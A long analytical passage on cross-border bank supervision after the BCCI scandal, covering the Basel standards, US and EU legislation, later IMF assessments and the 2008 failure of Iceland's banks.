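The double consent requirement would have added a check each time BCCI opened an office, and it had 365 offices by the end. Luxembourg, which was already complaining about its role, could have slowed the group's growth by withholding consent from BCCI SA. The standards would not have stopped the purchase of First American. The buyers were, on paper, a group of wealthy individuals, so the Federal Reserve had no foreign bank's home authority to consult. It asked whether BCCI was behind the purchase, and the investors lied. The standards depend on an application that names the real owner, and BCCI's front men did not submit one.

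The duty to review the division of work would also have applied, because BCCI's managers were based in London. But Luxembourg had already taken the step the standard later required when it opened a discussion in 1985 about who should lead, and the Bank of England declined the role. The Bank could have declined again under the 1992 text, but it would then have been host to a bank with no capable home authority, and the fourth standard would have set out how it should respond.

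Under the third standard, Luxembourg could have sent examiners or an auditor to the Cayman office. They would probably have found the same numbered loans that BCCI's auditors found in April 1986. A supervisor who knew of them in 1986 might have ended the fraud years earlier. But the right to inspect would be of little use to an authority without the staff to exercise it, and the examiners or auditor would have had no obvious reason to ask for ICIC's books. The third standard would not have helped the Federal Reserve when it asked the Bank of England about loans against First American's shares in 1990, because both were host authorities. The best-efforts commitment might have embarrassed the Bank of England into a fuller answer.

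The power to refuse also had limits. The first standard covers the "creation and maintenance" of foreign offices, but the procedure under the fourth starts when a bank asks for consent, and the Committee did not explain what a host should do about offices that were already open. BCCI had 45 offices in Britain by 1977. Only the Committee's twelve member countries had undertaken to follow the standards. BCCI operated in 69 countries, so at least 57 of them would have been free to let it in.

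Stand-alone supervision would have worked poorly for BCCI's British business, because a branch has no solvency separate from the rest of the bank. To supervise the business that way, the Bank of England would in practice have had to require a separate British subsidiary with its own capital, as Luxembourg suggested. British depositors might then have fared more like those in Hong Kong.

### Early judgements by Alford and GAO

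In the first published criticism of the standards, a law journal article titled *Basle Committee minimum standards*, Alford (1992) concluded that they did "not significantly improve international banking regulation". Alford thought that authorities would find them hard to implement and that gaps would still let banks avoid regulation. The BCCI case supports both points. The gaps include nominee owners and companies outside the declared group, and the allowance for "actively working" authorities shows that the standards were hard to implement.

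GAO was more favourable. Its staff interviewed supervisors, bankers and other experts in ten countries and finished their work in October 1993. They concluded that the Committee had addressed the right issues and that supervisors had not put its principles into practice. GAO saw a real change of tone in 1992, since the Committee had only "hoped" in 1983 that supervisors would gradually accept its principles. But it also described several obstacles:

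- The Committee had kept the standards general on purpose, so that countries with different laws could use them, and the supervisors GAO interviewed did not want numerical requirements or checklists.
- An authority could adopt the standards on paper and still collect false information, or fail to act on what it learned.
- Supervisors often lacked up-to-date knowledge of one another's methods. Each host had to gather the same facts about the same countries for itself.

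Officials told GAO that they knew of at least one "other BCCI" then doing international business, and that supervisors had agreed among themselves to limit its expansion. They did not name it. This suggests that informal contacts could contain a suspect bank better than they had in the 1980s, but the bank's customers were no better informed than BCCI's had been. One Committee official thought a blacklist of badly managed or badly supervised banks would be too difficult and controversial to publish.

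GAO's optimism rested partly on the Committee's 1988 capital accord, which set minimum bank capital at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets. That agreement was not binding either, yet every member country had implemented it, and nearly all other countries with large international banks had adopted it or were doing so. At the end of 1991 most large international banks were above the minimum. Supervisors had all feared that banks were short of capital, and each knew that strict rules in one country alone would drive banks to more lenient ones. The comparison is only partly convincing, because deciding whether a foreign authority supervises "capably" requires judgement, unlike checking whether a ratio exceeds 8 per cent, and a negative decision may offend a friendly government.

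The 1983 revision of the Concordat named no lead authority for groups with a holding company at the top, as BCCI had. GAO was therefore too generous in arguing that the Concordat already gave adequate guidance on groups like BCCI. The passage it quoted makes a bank's home authority responsible only for holding companies further down the group. A House of Commons committee, which read the text more accurately on this point, had proposed changing the Concordat because a college of regulators could not do the job of a lead regulator. The 1992 standards partly filled the gap by recognising a home authority for the group as well as for each bank.

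To improve compliance, GAO recommended that the Committee do more to collect and share information on national supervisory systems, and that it support voluntary peer reviews, in which experts from several countries assess another country's supervision. An international task force on money laundering already worked this way. The Federal Reserve and the US deposit insurer broadly agreed with the report but had doubts about peer review, because they feared it would leak confidential information and damage cooperation within the Committee. The Federal Reserve also asked what responsibility reviewers would bear if they praised a supervisor and a bank it oversaw then got into trouble.

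Almost nobody GAO spoke to wanted a supranational supervisor. Richard Dale, an academic, favoured an organisation with wide membership and enforcement powers like those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but conceded that it was unrealistic at the time.

### Secrecy and inspection in the 1996 report

By the end of 1994, supervisors were having enough trouble applying the standards that the Committee set up a working group with the Offshore Group of Banking Supervisors. The Offshore Group, formed in 1980, had 19 members, including the Cayman Islands, Hong Kong and the Bahamas. Officials from the Cayman Islands, Guernsey, Bermuda and Singapore served on the working group with counterparts from the United States, Britain, Germany, Italy and Switzerland. Their report, the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996), contains 29 recommendations. Supervisors from 140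 countries discussed it in Stockholm in June 1996 and agreed to work towards implementing it.

Bank secrecy was the main obstacle to the third standard. The working group made progress by treating a bank's assets separately from its liabilities. Most risks to solvency arise from loans and other assets, so the group called it "essential" that countries amend any law that blocked information about business other than deposits. Secrecy laws mainly protect depositors, and a home authority does not routinely need their names. It usually needs only the size of the largest deposits and some idea of where they come from.

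There were exceptions. A home authority might need names to check whether a bank relied too heavily on one depositor, to trace everything a bank had done for one client and its related companies, or to follow up a suspicion of serious crime. The second of these describes the problem of the Gokals, who borrowed from BCCI through some 700 companies. Where local law allowed access to names, the host could attach conditions:

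- The request must have a specific supervisory purpose.
- Only officials engaged in supervision may see the information, and they may not normally pass it on without the host's consent.
- The home authority must take all possible steps to keep it confidential.
- Information should flow in both directions, though not necessarily in equal amounts.
- The home authority must consult the host before acting on what it learns.

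The second condition was hard to guarantee. In many countries a court can order a supervisor to hand over information, and in a few a parliamentary committee can do the same. The working group suggested that the home authority warn the court that other supervisors might stop cooperating with it if the information were disclosed. A host with good reason to doubt that its information would stay confidential could refuse to provide it. This was a reasonable protection for customers, but it also gave reluctant offshore centres an argument for refusing.

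The Committee's report offers six methods for inspecting a bank's foreign office. Examiners from the home authority can visit alone or accompanied by the host, or the two authorities can visit jointly, with the host handling sensitive customer files. The host or an approved outside auditor can also carry out the examination. Finally, the bank's internal auditors can do it and report to the supervisors. The home authority may choose to make its own visit after consulting the host. The group also drew up a standard routine in which the home authority gives notice, explains its purpose and promises confidentiality, and the host points out any restricted records. The host may stop a visit if it believes the examiners have come for a purpose other than supervision.

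The members could not agree on how to handle evidence of crime. If a home authority's examiners discover a serious offence, the report allows the authority to go straight to its own prosecutors when its law requires this, as long as it informs the host. Some members "strongly" believed that it should first get the host's approval.

### Judging other supervisors

The first standard had told host authorities to judge home authorities without giving them a common measure. An earlier survey by the Committee relied on what each country reported about itself, and nobody had verified the answers. The working group therefore wrote a checklist, despite the dislike of checklists that GAO had recorded. Among other things, a host should ask whether the home authority can:

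- verify the financial information it receives from the group;
- see transactions with sister companies and non-bank affiliates, as well as with subsidiaries;
- prohibit company structures that deliberately impede supervision;
- inspect offices abroad;
- point to a record of effective action when problems arose.

The working group also distinguished consolidated accounting, which it called "a mechanical process", from consolidated supervision, which requires judgement about all the risks a group runs, wherever it books them. BCCI had published consolidated accounts for years. The question about sister companies would have drawn attention to dealings between BCCI's main banks and its Hong Kong subsidiary, and perhaps to ICIC.

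The working group accepted that two hosts using the same checklist could reach different conclusions about the same home authority. A host with few staff has to rely more on the home authority and should demand more of it. The group could not find anyone to make a single assessment for everyone. Members had no enthusiasm for using rating agencies or accounting firms, and the Basel Committee refused to let its own secretariat do the work because people might take the result as a "seal of approval".

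The Offshore Group went further than the Basel Committee was prepared to. It had begun to send an independent observer to countries that wanted to join, with a list of 18 questions about their laws, staff, inspections and willingness to share information. It could then admit the applicant, give it observer status if it was likely to meet the standards within two years, or reject it. Existing members would face the same test within about five years. The Committee encouraged its member countries to help with these visits, and agreed to keep a list of retired supervisors and other qualified people who could make them.

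### Shell branches and banks with the same owner

The working group then addressed structures that could leave an office without an effective supervisor. A shell branch is a booking centre licensed in one country and managed from another. If the managers are in a third country, neither home nor host, each of the three authorities may assume that another is supervising the branch. Under the 1996 recommendations, the licensing authority must notify the other two and establish how they will supervise the branch before it grants the licence. The home authority is ultimately responsible for closing any gap in supervision. Its examiners should be able to read the branch's books wherever the bank keeps them, and the licensing country's secrecy law should never prevent this.

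Parallel-owned banks have the same owner but belong to different groups, so neither appears in the other's consolidated accounts. The owner can still move money between them when one is in trouble. The working group wanted supervisors to bring such banks under consolidated supervision, if necessary by forcing the owner to reorganise. The proposal would have ruled out at least the original version of the 1990 plan to divide BCCI into three banks under one owner. It would also have applied to ICIC Overseas if any supervisor had recognised its connection to BCCI.

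The group issued a general warning about banks from weakly regulated centres, and said the danger was greater if the parent was an unsupervised holding company. It advised hosts to be "extremely cautious" about admitting them. Any authority that licensed a bank had to monitor that bank's business worldwide.

In 2003 the Committee published fuller guidance on both structures, and in 2026 it put the main points into draft consolidated guidelines. The relevant chapter, *Consolidated supervision* (2026), starts from the presumption that supervisors should not permit parallel-owned banks. It lists signs of a hidden link between a domestic and a foreign bank. One is that the domestic bank's shareholders have borrowed from the foreign bank and pledged their shares as collateral, which is how BCCI acquired First American. The Committee concedes that supervisors may not know that such a link exists.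 It also warns that loans to buy a bank's shares can create capital without new money.

The same chapter helps explain the Bank of England's refusal to lead in 1985. The Committee says that making the supervisor of the largest parallel bank the lead supervisor for all of them would be unworkable in many jurisdictions. The lead supervisor may have no right to see the foreign banks' records or inspect their offices, and no power to give them orders. It would spend money on supervising banks that pay it no fees, and their depositors might expect it to rescue them. The Bank of England had much the same worries about BCCI. Where a supervisor can obtain neither information nor cooperation, the Committee proposes ring-fencing the domestic bank by limiting its dealings with the others.

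### The Core Principles and how countries measure up

Consolidated supervision reached a much wider group of countries through the Core Principles, a general set of standards for bank supervision. Group of Seven leaders had called for stronger financial systems at their Lyon summit in June 1996, and the Basel Committee's *Basle Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (1997) followed. The Committee wrote the principles with supervisors from outside the Group of Ten. It then added the *Core Principles methodology*, which made them a benchmark for assessing individual countries. The 2006 version had 25 principles, and the current version has 29.

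Better Regulation's *Principle 12* (2024) reproduces the current text of Principle 12, which requires the supervisor to supervise "the banking group on a consolidated basis". Its reference documents include the 1983 Concordat and the 1996 report. Other principles forbid countries to license shell banks, which have no real management where they are incorporated and belong to no supervised group.

The IMF and the World Bank assess countries against the Core Principles when they review national financial systems. These assessments gave supervisors something close to the outside review GAO had wanted, without requiring the Committee to judge its own members. *Good Supervision*, an IMF working paper by Adrian, Moretti and colleagues (2023), analysed 60 of the assessments from 2012 to June 2023 and found steady progress on capital and liquidity rules but much slower progress on supervision itself.

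| Problem in national supervision | Share of the 60 assessments |
|---|---|
| Insufficient or poor-quality data from banks | Nearly two-thirds |
| Meaningful weaknesses in the framework for corrective action | About one-third |
| Delayed action by the supervisor | One-fifth |
| No legal protection for supervisory staff, or seriously deficient protection | Nearly one-fifth |

Countries did worst on the principle that covers supervisors' independence, accountability, resources and legal protection. Lack of independence was the most common weakness, often because governments influenced appointments, dismissals or important decisions. Some supervisors still lacked the power to obtain information about a bank's wider group, the first requirement the 1992 standards set for a home authority. In advanced economies, on-site inspection was the second-largest weakness among supervisory techniques, according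 to a European Central Bank (2025) account of the IMF paper.

These figures do not measure the effect of the 1992 standards. The assessors graded countries on the whole of bank supervision, against requirements that the Committee had raised in 2012, so a poor grade may reflect the stricter requirements. They also did not separately assess compliance with the 1996 recommendations. The Committee classes that report as a guideline, and its *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026) says that IMF and World Bank reviews do not cover guidelines. A country can therefore receive a good grade without anyone having checked whether it follows the 29 recommendations. *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026) repeats the Committee's position that its decisions "have no legal force".

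On this evidence, Alford was right about implementation, which remains uneven more than thirty years later. His broader conclusion now looks too harsh. In 1991 a host authority could treat the lack of a capable home authority as outside its responsibility. The standards made it a reason to refuse a licence, as a stricter American law had already done in December 1991. The Core Principles then led outsiders to grade nearly every country on consolidated supervision. GAO's diagnosis has held up better, because most of the weaknesses in the IMF's data concern how supervisors use their powers and information.

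The bank failures of March 2023 support the same conclusion. Adrian and colleagues report that American supervisors had identified several of the weaknesses at the banks that failed, including Silicon Valley Bank, but did not insist that the banks fix them in time. In Switzerland, where the authorities had to arrange a takeover of Credit Suisse, IMF assessors had warned in 2014 that the supervisor had too few resources for its tasks. They had also urged it to rely less on external auditors to do its work.

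## The American and European laws passed after BCCI

The Basel standards of 1992, under which supervisors were supposed to turn away banks without a capable home authority, were not binding. The United States had already enacted a stricter version of that rule in December 1991. The European Community passed two directives, in 1992 and 1995, that member states had to turn into national law.

Congress gave the Federal Reserve more power to refuse entry to foreign banks. In Europe's single market, a bank licensed in one member state could open branches in the others without a second licence, so host countries had little power to refuse them. The Community instead tried to make sure that each bank had the right home authority.

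### The gap in American law

The Federal Reserve sent Congress a draft of the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in May 1991, two months before BCCI closed. GAO's 1994 report traces the draft to BCCI's secret control of American banks and to allegations that the Atlanta agency of an Italian bank, Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, had hidden much of its lending from examiners and perhaps from its own head office.

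Both banks had state licences. A 1978 law allowed a foreign bank to open a branch or agency with a licence from either a state or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks. If the bank chose a state licence, no federal authority reviewed its entry or could close the office later. The Federal Reserve could examine BCCI's state-chartered offices, so the Senate Foreign Relations Committee overstated the gap when it wrote that the Federal Reserve had "no jurisdiction whatsoever" over them. State supervisors could license and close offices, but they could not examine a bank's offices in other states.

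The gap affected most foreign banks in the United States. The number of foreign banks with American offices rose from 94 in 1978 to 299 by December 1992. GAO's *Foreign Banks* (1996) counts 545 branches and agencies at the end of 1995, of which 473 had state licences.

### What the 1991 Act requires

Since the Act, a foreign bank has needed the Federal Reserve's approval as well as a licence from a state or the OCC. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, sets two main conditions. The bank must do banking business outside the United States and be subject to "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis" by its home authorities. It must also give the Federal Reserve the information needed to assess the application.

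The Federal Reserve may, but need not, consider the home authority's consent, the bank's resources and managers, and its record of obeying American law. It may also consider whether the bank has promised access to information about its affiliates, including those abroad. Its rules require the bank to describe any laws that would prevent it from keeping that promise.

Most of these provisions correspond to something that had gone wrong with BCCI.

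| Provision | BCCI's case |
|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve must approve every new branch and agency | States had admitted BCCI's agencies without a federal decision |
| A home authority must supervise the whole bank | Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands each oversaw a part |
| The bank must supply information, and the Federal Reserve may ask for assurances about affiliates | BCCI kept its side agreements on First American's shares outside the United States |
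| The Federal Reserve may examine all American offices and affiliates, and request simultaneous examinations | Several American agencies each knew something about BCCI |
| The Federal Reserve may close state-licensed offices | Only the states could close BCCI's agencies |
| After a money-laundering conviction, the Federal Reserve must start proceedings to close the offices (added in 1992) | BCCI pleaded guilty in January 1990, and the Federal Reserve was still forcing it out in spring 1991 |

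Congress originally let the Federal Reserve close a foreign bank's state-licensed offices on two grounds. The first was that no home authority supervised the bank as a whole. The second was that the bank appeared to have broken the law or followed unsafe practices in the United States, so that its continued presence would be against the public interest. The bank normally gets a hearing first, but the Federal Reserve can skip it in urgent cases. An order takes effect within 120 days unless the Federal Reserve extends the period, and the bank has 30 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. For offices with federal licences, the Federal Reserve can only recommend closure to the OCC.

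By the end of 1995 the Federal Reserve had used this power to order Daiwa Bank to end its American banking business. Daiwa was from Japan, a member of the Basel Committee, so having a respected home supervisor did not protect a bank from expulsion.

The Act would not reliably have stopped the purchase of First American. New Federal Reserve rules required foreign banks to apply before acquiring more than 5 per cent of an American bank, but BCCI had bought its shares through nominees. The Act would have helped indirectly, by giving the Federal Reserve grounds to expel BCCI and a stronger claim to its records of loans secured by those shares.

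Congress also ordered a study of whether foreign banks should have to turn their American branches into subsidiaries. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed a general requirement in December 1992. Foreign supervisors had told GAO that it would sharply limit lending, because subsidiaries, unlike branches, cannot lend on the strength of their parents' capital. The Hong Kong depositors' full recovery supports requiring subsidiaries, but the United States needed the requirement less than most countries because its liquidators already ring-fenced the assets of failed branches.

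### How the Federal Reserve judges a home authority

In January 1993 the Federal Reserve published its final rules for applying the entry test. A bank passes if its home authority receives enough information on its worldwide operations, including its relationships with affiliates, to assess its overall financial condition and its compliance with the law. The Federal Reserve looks at how far the home authority:

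- makes sure that the bank has adequate procedures for controlling its activities worldwide;
- obtains information on foreign offices and subsidiaries through examinations, audits or other reports;
- obtains information on dealings between the bank and its affiliates;
- receives worldwide consolidated accounts, or something comparable;
- evaluates standards such as capital on a worldwide basis.

The Federal Reserve called these factors "simply indicia" and made none of them mandatory. BCCI had consolidated accounts and audit reports, but it would have done badly on worldwide control and on dealings with affiliates such as ICIC. An examiner who gave most weight to the accounts might still have been satisfied, so the test depends heavily on the examiner's judgement.

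The Federal Reserve applies a looser test to representative offices, which find customers for a bank but cannot take deposits or make loans. Before 1991, federal law only required them to register with the Treasury. They now need approval too, but the U.S. Code requires the Federal Reserve only to "take into account" the standards for branches.

### An application from filing to decision

Under guidelines that the Federal Reserve issued in March 1993, an application for a New York branch would go through these steps:

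1. The bank files with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and encloses its state or OCC application. The Federal Reserve encourages it to meet staff beforehand.
2. The New York staff send a copy to the Board in Washington within one business day. Both staffs then have 15 business days to request missing information.
3. The bank has 20 business days to reply. If it misses the deadline, the Federal Reserve normally returns the application.
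4. The staffs have 10 more business days to accept the application as complete or ask further questions, which the bank must answer within another 10.
5. After acceptance, the staffs have 60 days to analyse the application, complete background checks and question the home authorities.
6. The Board makes its decision.

With one round of questions, this comes to about four months. Approved applications filed after the guidelines took 293 days on average, 130 to reach acceptance and 163 more to reach approval. Those filed earlier had averaged 574 days. Staff told GAO that background checks, translations and questions about home supervision caused much of the delay. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the averages include only applications approved by January 1996 and omit slow ones filed under the new guidelines that were still pending.

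By 29 January 1996, the Federal Reserve had received 96 applications under the Act. It had approved 45, from banks in 23 countries, and was reviewing 28. Banks had withdrawn 17, and the Federal Reserve had returned six, five for lack of information. It had not formally rejected any. Some banks withdrew for reasons that included their supervision at home, which suggests that the test worked partly by discouraging weak applicants before a decision. The withdrawals spared foreign governments public criticism of their supervisors, but left outsiders with little evidence of what standard of supervision the Federal Reserve required.

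### The relaxation of 1996

The original test made no exception for banks from countries still building a system of consolidated supervision. Congress added one on 30 September 1996. The Federal Reserve may now approve a bank if its home authorities are "actively working" towards consolidated supervision and all other factors favour approval. It must consider whether the bank has procedures against money laundering, and it can attach conditions, such as limits on where the new office gets its funding. Congress also gave the Federal Reserve 180 days to decide each application, with one possible extension of the same length.

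The same amendment made it harder for the Federal Reserve to close an office because of weak home supervision. The Federal Reserve must now also find that the home authorities are not making "demonstrable progress". In 2010 Congress also allowed it to close the state-licensed offices of a foreign bank that threatens American financial stability if the bank's home country has neither adopted suitable regulation to reduce the risk nor made demonstrable progress towards it.

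The exception brought American law closer to the Basel standards, which also used the phrase "actively working". It gave governments a reason to start reforms that might take years, since their banks could benefit before the reforms were finished. But Congress set no deadline for finishing them, so the safeguard is the Federal Reserve's willingness to impose and enforce conditions.

### Europe's directive of 1992

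The European Economic Community's 1983 directive on consolidated supervision did not cover groups headed by a holding company, as BCCI was. The Community replaced it with *Council Directive 92/30/EEC* (1992), adopted on 6 April. Supervisors now had to apply the main prudential standards to a whole bank holding company group, not only the bank, according to IELR's *EC Adopts Consolidated Bank Supervision Plan* (1992). The change took effect in January 1993. The directive also became part of the agreement that extends the single market to countries such as Iceland and Norway, according to EFTA's *Council Directive 92/30/EEC* (1992).

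The 1992 directive would have brought BCCI's holding company under consolidated supervision, but Luxembourg would still have lacked the staff to supervise a group run from London.

### The "post-BCCI" directive of 1995

The second directive, the European Union's *European Parliament and Council Directive 95/26/EC* (1995), dealt with that mismatch. It covered insurers, investment firms and investment funds as well as banks, and gave member states until July 1996 to comply. British regulators call it the *Post-BCCI Directive*, its name in the FCA's glossary, although the text refers only to "certain events".

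A bank chartered in the European Union must have its head office in the same member state as its registered office, the legal address that determines its home authority. BCCI SA had its registered office in Luxembourg and its managers in Leadenhall Street. Under this rule, it would have had to obtain a British charter, as Luxembourg proposed in 1985, or move its managers to Luxembourg. The 1990 move to Abu Dhabi would also have broken the rule. But the rule doesn't apply to companies chartered outside the Union, so BCCI Overseas could have kept its Cayman charter and its managers in London.

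The directive's preamble also addresses jurisdictional arbitrage, which means placing an activity where the rules restrict it least while still serving other markets. Under it, authorities should refuse or withdraw a licence if a firm has clearly chosen one member state's law to evade the stricter standards of another where it does most of its business. This describes BCCI SA well, but a supervisor would have to show why the bank chose its charter. The head-office rule is easier to apply because it depends on where the managers work. The European Union (2000) repeated the head-office rule when it merged its banking directives.

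Two parties have close links if one owns at least 20 per cent of the other or controls it, or if the same person permanently controls both. Authorities must refuse a licence if such links, the law of a country outside the European Union, or difficulty in enforcing that law would prevent effective supervision. ICIC fits this description, since BCCI's managers controlled it under the protection of Cayman secrecy laws. A supervisor would still have had to discover the connection, but would no longer have needed proof of fraud to refuse BCCI a licence.

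The directive requires auditors to promptly tell supervisors about anything that may seriously breach the licensing rules, threaten the firm's survival or lead them to qualify the accounts. This includes anything they discover while auditing a company linked to the firm by control. Auditors who report in good faith are not liable for breaking confidentiality. In 1986 BCCI's auditors had found heavy treasury losses and had not told the Bank of England. The new duty would probably have brought that news to supervisors sooner, at least from auditors in Europe, but Price Waterhouse's separate Cayman partnership was outside the Union's jurisdiction. The directive also could not make supervisors act, and Price Waterhouse had already told them about unpaid loans in 1989 and fraud in 1990.

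The directive allows supervisors to share confidential information with more bodies, including central banks, authorities that oversee liquidations or auditors, and investigators of company-law offences. Supervisors generally need another member state's consent before passing on information that came from it. Agencies failed to share information throughout the BCCI case, and the directive removed a legal excuse for this. But most of these disclosure provisions permit sharing without requiring it, so they would not have obliged the Bank of England to answer the Federal Reserve's questions in 1990.

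### Market access as a means of enforcement

Congress could influence other countries' banking laws by making reform a condition of their banks' entry to the American market. At the end of 1995, 371 foreign banks had offices or subsidiaries in the United States, with $974 billion in assets. A government that left its banks without consolidated supervision risked shutting them out of that market, and banks that wanted to expand there had a reason to press for reform at home. GAO expected the Act to encourage such reform, even though Congress had written it to protect the American market rather than to improve supervision elsewhere.

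The close-links rule gave Europe similar influence, because a bank could now lose its European licence over a country's secrecy law. In both cases the penalty fell on a bank, which made it easier to impose than a sanction against a government.

Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, later argued in *Trust and Global Banking* (2023) that the approach had worked. He said other countries had passed similar laws and were "leveling up" by requiring consolidated supervision of all internationally active banks. He gave no examples, and the IMF's assessments show that practice remains uneven. Restricting market access also does not constrain banks that stay out of the large markets or that enter them through nominees, as BCCI did.

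### The gaps that remained

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee welcomed the 1991 Act but identified three remaining problems, the first of which was weak home authorities. The committee feared that the Act would keep out banks with no central regulator but admit those based entirely in a lenient centre such as the Cayman Islands. It underestimated the entry test, which requires the Federal Reserve to find that a bank's home supervision is comprehensive. But the Federal Reserve chose flexible criteria, so the committee was right that much would depend on how strictly officials applied them.

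Secrecy laws were the second problem. The Federal Reserve could demand records from a foreign bank as a condition of doing business in the United States, but it had no such power over banks that did no business there. If BCCI had sent money to one of those banks in a secrecy haven, investigators might still have been unable to trace it further. The committee wanted American officials to press other governments, starting with Britain's, to change their confidentiality laws.

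The committee's third concern was poor coordination within the United States, where four federal agencies and about 52 state regulators supervised banks. In 1981 the OCC had information about BCCI's possible use of nominees and failed to pass it to the Federal Reserve. In 1985 the deposit insurer approved Ghaith Pharaon's purchase of Independence Bank. It knew that he owned shares in BCCI and was putting a senior BCCI officer in charge, but it did not consult the OCC or the Federal Reserve about him. Independence Bank failed in January 1992, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $130 million to $140 million.

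The committee suggested a central database of applications, examinations and correspondence for every federally regulated institution. The Act more modestly directed the Federal Reserve to coordinate examinations. The regulators wrote a joint manual in 1993 and planned each year's examinations together. GAO found that they examined an average of 97 per cent of foreign branches and agencies on time from 1993 to 1995. These examinations dealt with offices that openly belonged to foreign banks, whereas Independence Bank had belonged, on paper, to a private investor.

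### The complaint from small states

A few rich countries could thus set conditions for everyone else by controlling access to their markets. Zagaris (1992), in *Basle Committee on Banking Supervision Issues New Standards for International Bank Operations*, predicted that the Basel standards would mainly put pressure on small jurisdictions that did not meet them. The same applied to the American law. A small country had to pay for examiners and amend its secrecy laws or see its banks turned away, although it had no vote in Congress and no seat on the Basel Committee. Some of the supervisors and experts who spoke to GAO thought outsiders might see the Committee as an "exclusive club", and one foreign supervisor wanted it to include more of Asia and the Caribbean.

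Committee representatives replied that they consulted non-members on every initiative and that a larger membership would make agreement harder, but consultation did not give small states a say in the decision. A better reply is that weak supervision puts depositors in other countries at risk. Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands had chartered BCCI, whose depositors mostly lived elsewhere, and those depositors lost money when supervision failed. A host that insists on proper supervision shifts part of that burden back to the country that attracts the banks. The complaint is stronger for a poor country with sound banks and too few examiners, which the original American test treated like a secrecy haven. Under the 1996 exception, such a country's banks could enter the American market while it trained more examiners.

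## Iceland's banks in 2008: a home authority too small for its banks

The standards and laws that followed BCCI were meant to put every international bank under one home authority responsible for supervising the whole group. Iceland's three largest banks, Glitnir, Kaupthing and Landsbanki, had such an authority. They were chartered and headquartered in Iceland, and European law made Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) responsible for each group as a whole. All three failed between 7 and 9 October 2008.

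### Nine times the national economy

At the turn of the century the three banks mainly served Icelanders, and their combined assets slightly exceeded Iceland's annual gross domestic product (GDP). By the end of 2007 their assets were nine times GDP, according to the Special Investigation Commission's *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010), part of an inquiry for Iceland's parliament. The banks funded much of this growth by selling bonds abroad. When bond investors lost confidence, the banks turned to foreign savers.

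This left the banks without a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to sound banks when they run out of cash. Iceland's central bank could create krónur, but foreign savers would want pounds or euros. By the end of 2007, the banks' foreign deposits were eight times the central bank's foreign exchange reserves.

Some of the banks' capital was also doubtful because, as at BCCI, the banks lent customers money to buy the banks' own shares and took the shares as collateral. By September 2008 Kaupthing held almost 42 per cent of its own shares this way. Landsbanki had placed 13.2 per cent of its shares with eight offshore companies and did not tell supervisors that it controlled the companies.

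### The FME's staff and powers

In 2007 the FME had 44 full-time employees to supervise banks, insurers, pension funds and securities markets, according to its actuary (Freyr, 2007, *Icelandic insurance market from the perspective of the Financial Supervisory Authority*). About half the staff worked on banking, according to a former head of Finland's supervisory authority (Jännäri, 2009, *Report on Banking Regulation and Supervision in Iceland*). That would be about 22 people to supervise the three banking groups and every smaller bank.

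The banks paid far better than the FME, and more than a quarter of the FME's staff left in 2006. Financial firms covered the FME's costs through fees and lobbied successfully against increases. In late 2007 the FME gained access to a database of share trades that would have shown the banks buying their own shares in bulk, but it had not installed the equipment to analyse the data.

Jännäri thought that the FME lacked the legal authority to stop the banks' expansion, and that national pride in the banks would have defeated any attempt. The Special Investigation Commission put more weight on the FME's failure to use the powers it had. The FME could have demanded more capital as the banks took greater risks. When banks broke the limits on loans to a single group of borrowers, it often dealt with them informally, which left it no basis for imposing penalties. The commission's account is more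 convincing for the years of growth. By 2008, though, the FME needed the power to take over a failing bank, which it did not have until 6 October.

### British and Dutch savings under an Icelandic licence

Iceland takes part in Europe's single market through the European Economic Area, so Landsbanki could open branches in Britain and the Netherlands on its Icelandic licence, a right known as the European passport. In October 2006 Landsbanki's London branch launched Icesave, an online savings account with high interest rates. By September 2008 British savers had £4.8 billion in it. The Amsterdam branch began offering Icesave on 29 May 2008, weeks after a run on the London accounts, and took in €1.7 billion by September.

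Kaupthing collected British savings through Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander, a London subsidiary with a British licence. The host authority was the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had taken over bank supervision from the Bank of England in 1998. The FSA had much more power over Kaupthing's subsidiary than over Landsbanki's branch.

| | Landsbanki's London branch | Kaupthing's London subsidiary |
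|---|---|---|
| Licence | Icelandic | British |
| Authority responsible for solvency | FME | FSA |
| Authority responsible for liquidity | FSA, in cooperation with Iceland | FSA |
| First guarantor of deposits | Icelandic fund, up to €20,887 per saver | British scheme |

In early July 2008 the FSA told Landsbanki to move the Icesave accounts into a British subsidiary. The move required Landsbanki to transfer assets that the FSA would accept as backing for the deposits. Its loan contracts and the limits on large exposures hindered this, and its chief executives feared that the British authorities would reject the assets on offer. The Special Investigation Commission found no formal effort by any Icelandic authority to force the transfer. Ministers, the central bank and the FME each told the commission that others were responsible for doing so.

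The Dutch central bank, which supervised banks in the Netherlands, asked the FME on 14 August to stop Landsbanki from taking new deposits there. The FME answered the next day that the Dutch arguments did not justify this. In the commission's view, the FME mainly presented Landsbanki's case to foreign supervisors when it should have proposed a solution of its own.

### October 2008, day by day

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September, and lending between banks froze. On 29 September Iceland's government announced it would buy 75 per cent of Glitnir for €600 million, nearly a quarter of the central bank's foreign exchange reserves. The plan alarmed creditors, and savers withdrew about £500 million from Icesave within a week.

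- **Friday 3 October.** The European Central Bank demanded €640 million from Glitnir and €400 million from Landsbanki as security for existing loans. The FSA told Landsbanki to deposit about £200 million at the Bank of England by Monday, to cover further withdrawals.
- **Sunday 5 October.** The European Central Bank withdrew its demands. Landsbanki's chief executives asked the FSA to speed up the move to a British subsidiary, but the run was already under way.
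- **Monday 6 October.** Iceland's central bank refused to lend Landsbanki the money for the FSA. It lent Kaupthing €500 million against shares in a Danish subsidiary. That evening the British authorities closed Landsbanki's London branch, and shortly before midnight Iceland's parliament passed an Emergency Act that let the FME take over banks.
- **Tuesday 7 October.** The FME took control of Landsbanki and Glitnir.
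- **Wednesday 8 October.** Britain froze Landsbanki's assets. The FSA stopped Kaupthing's subsidiary from taking deposits, and a British court put it into administration.
- **Thursday 9 October.** The FME took control of Kaupthing. Under Kaupthing's loan contracts, the failure of a large subsidiary counted as a default by the parent.

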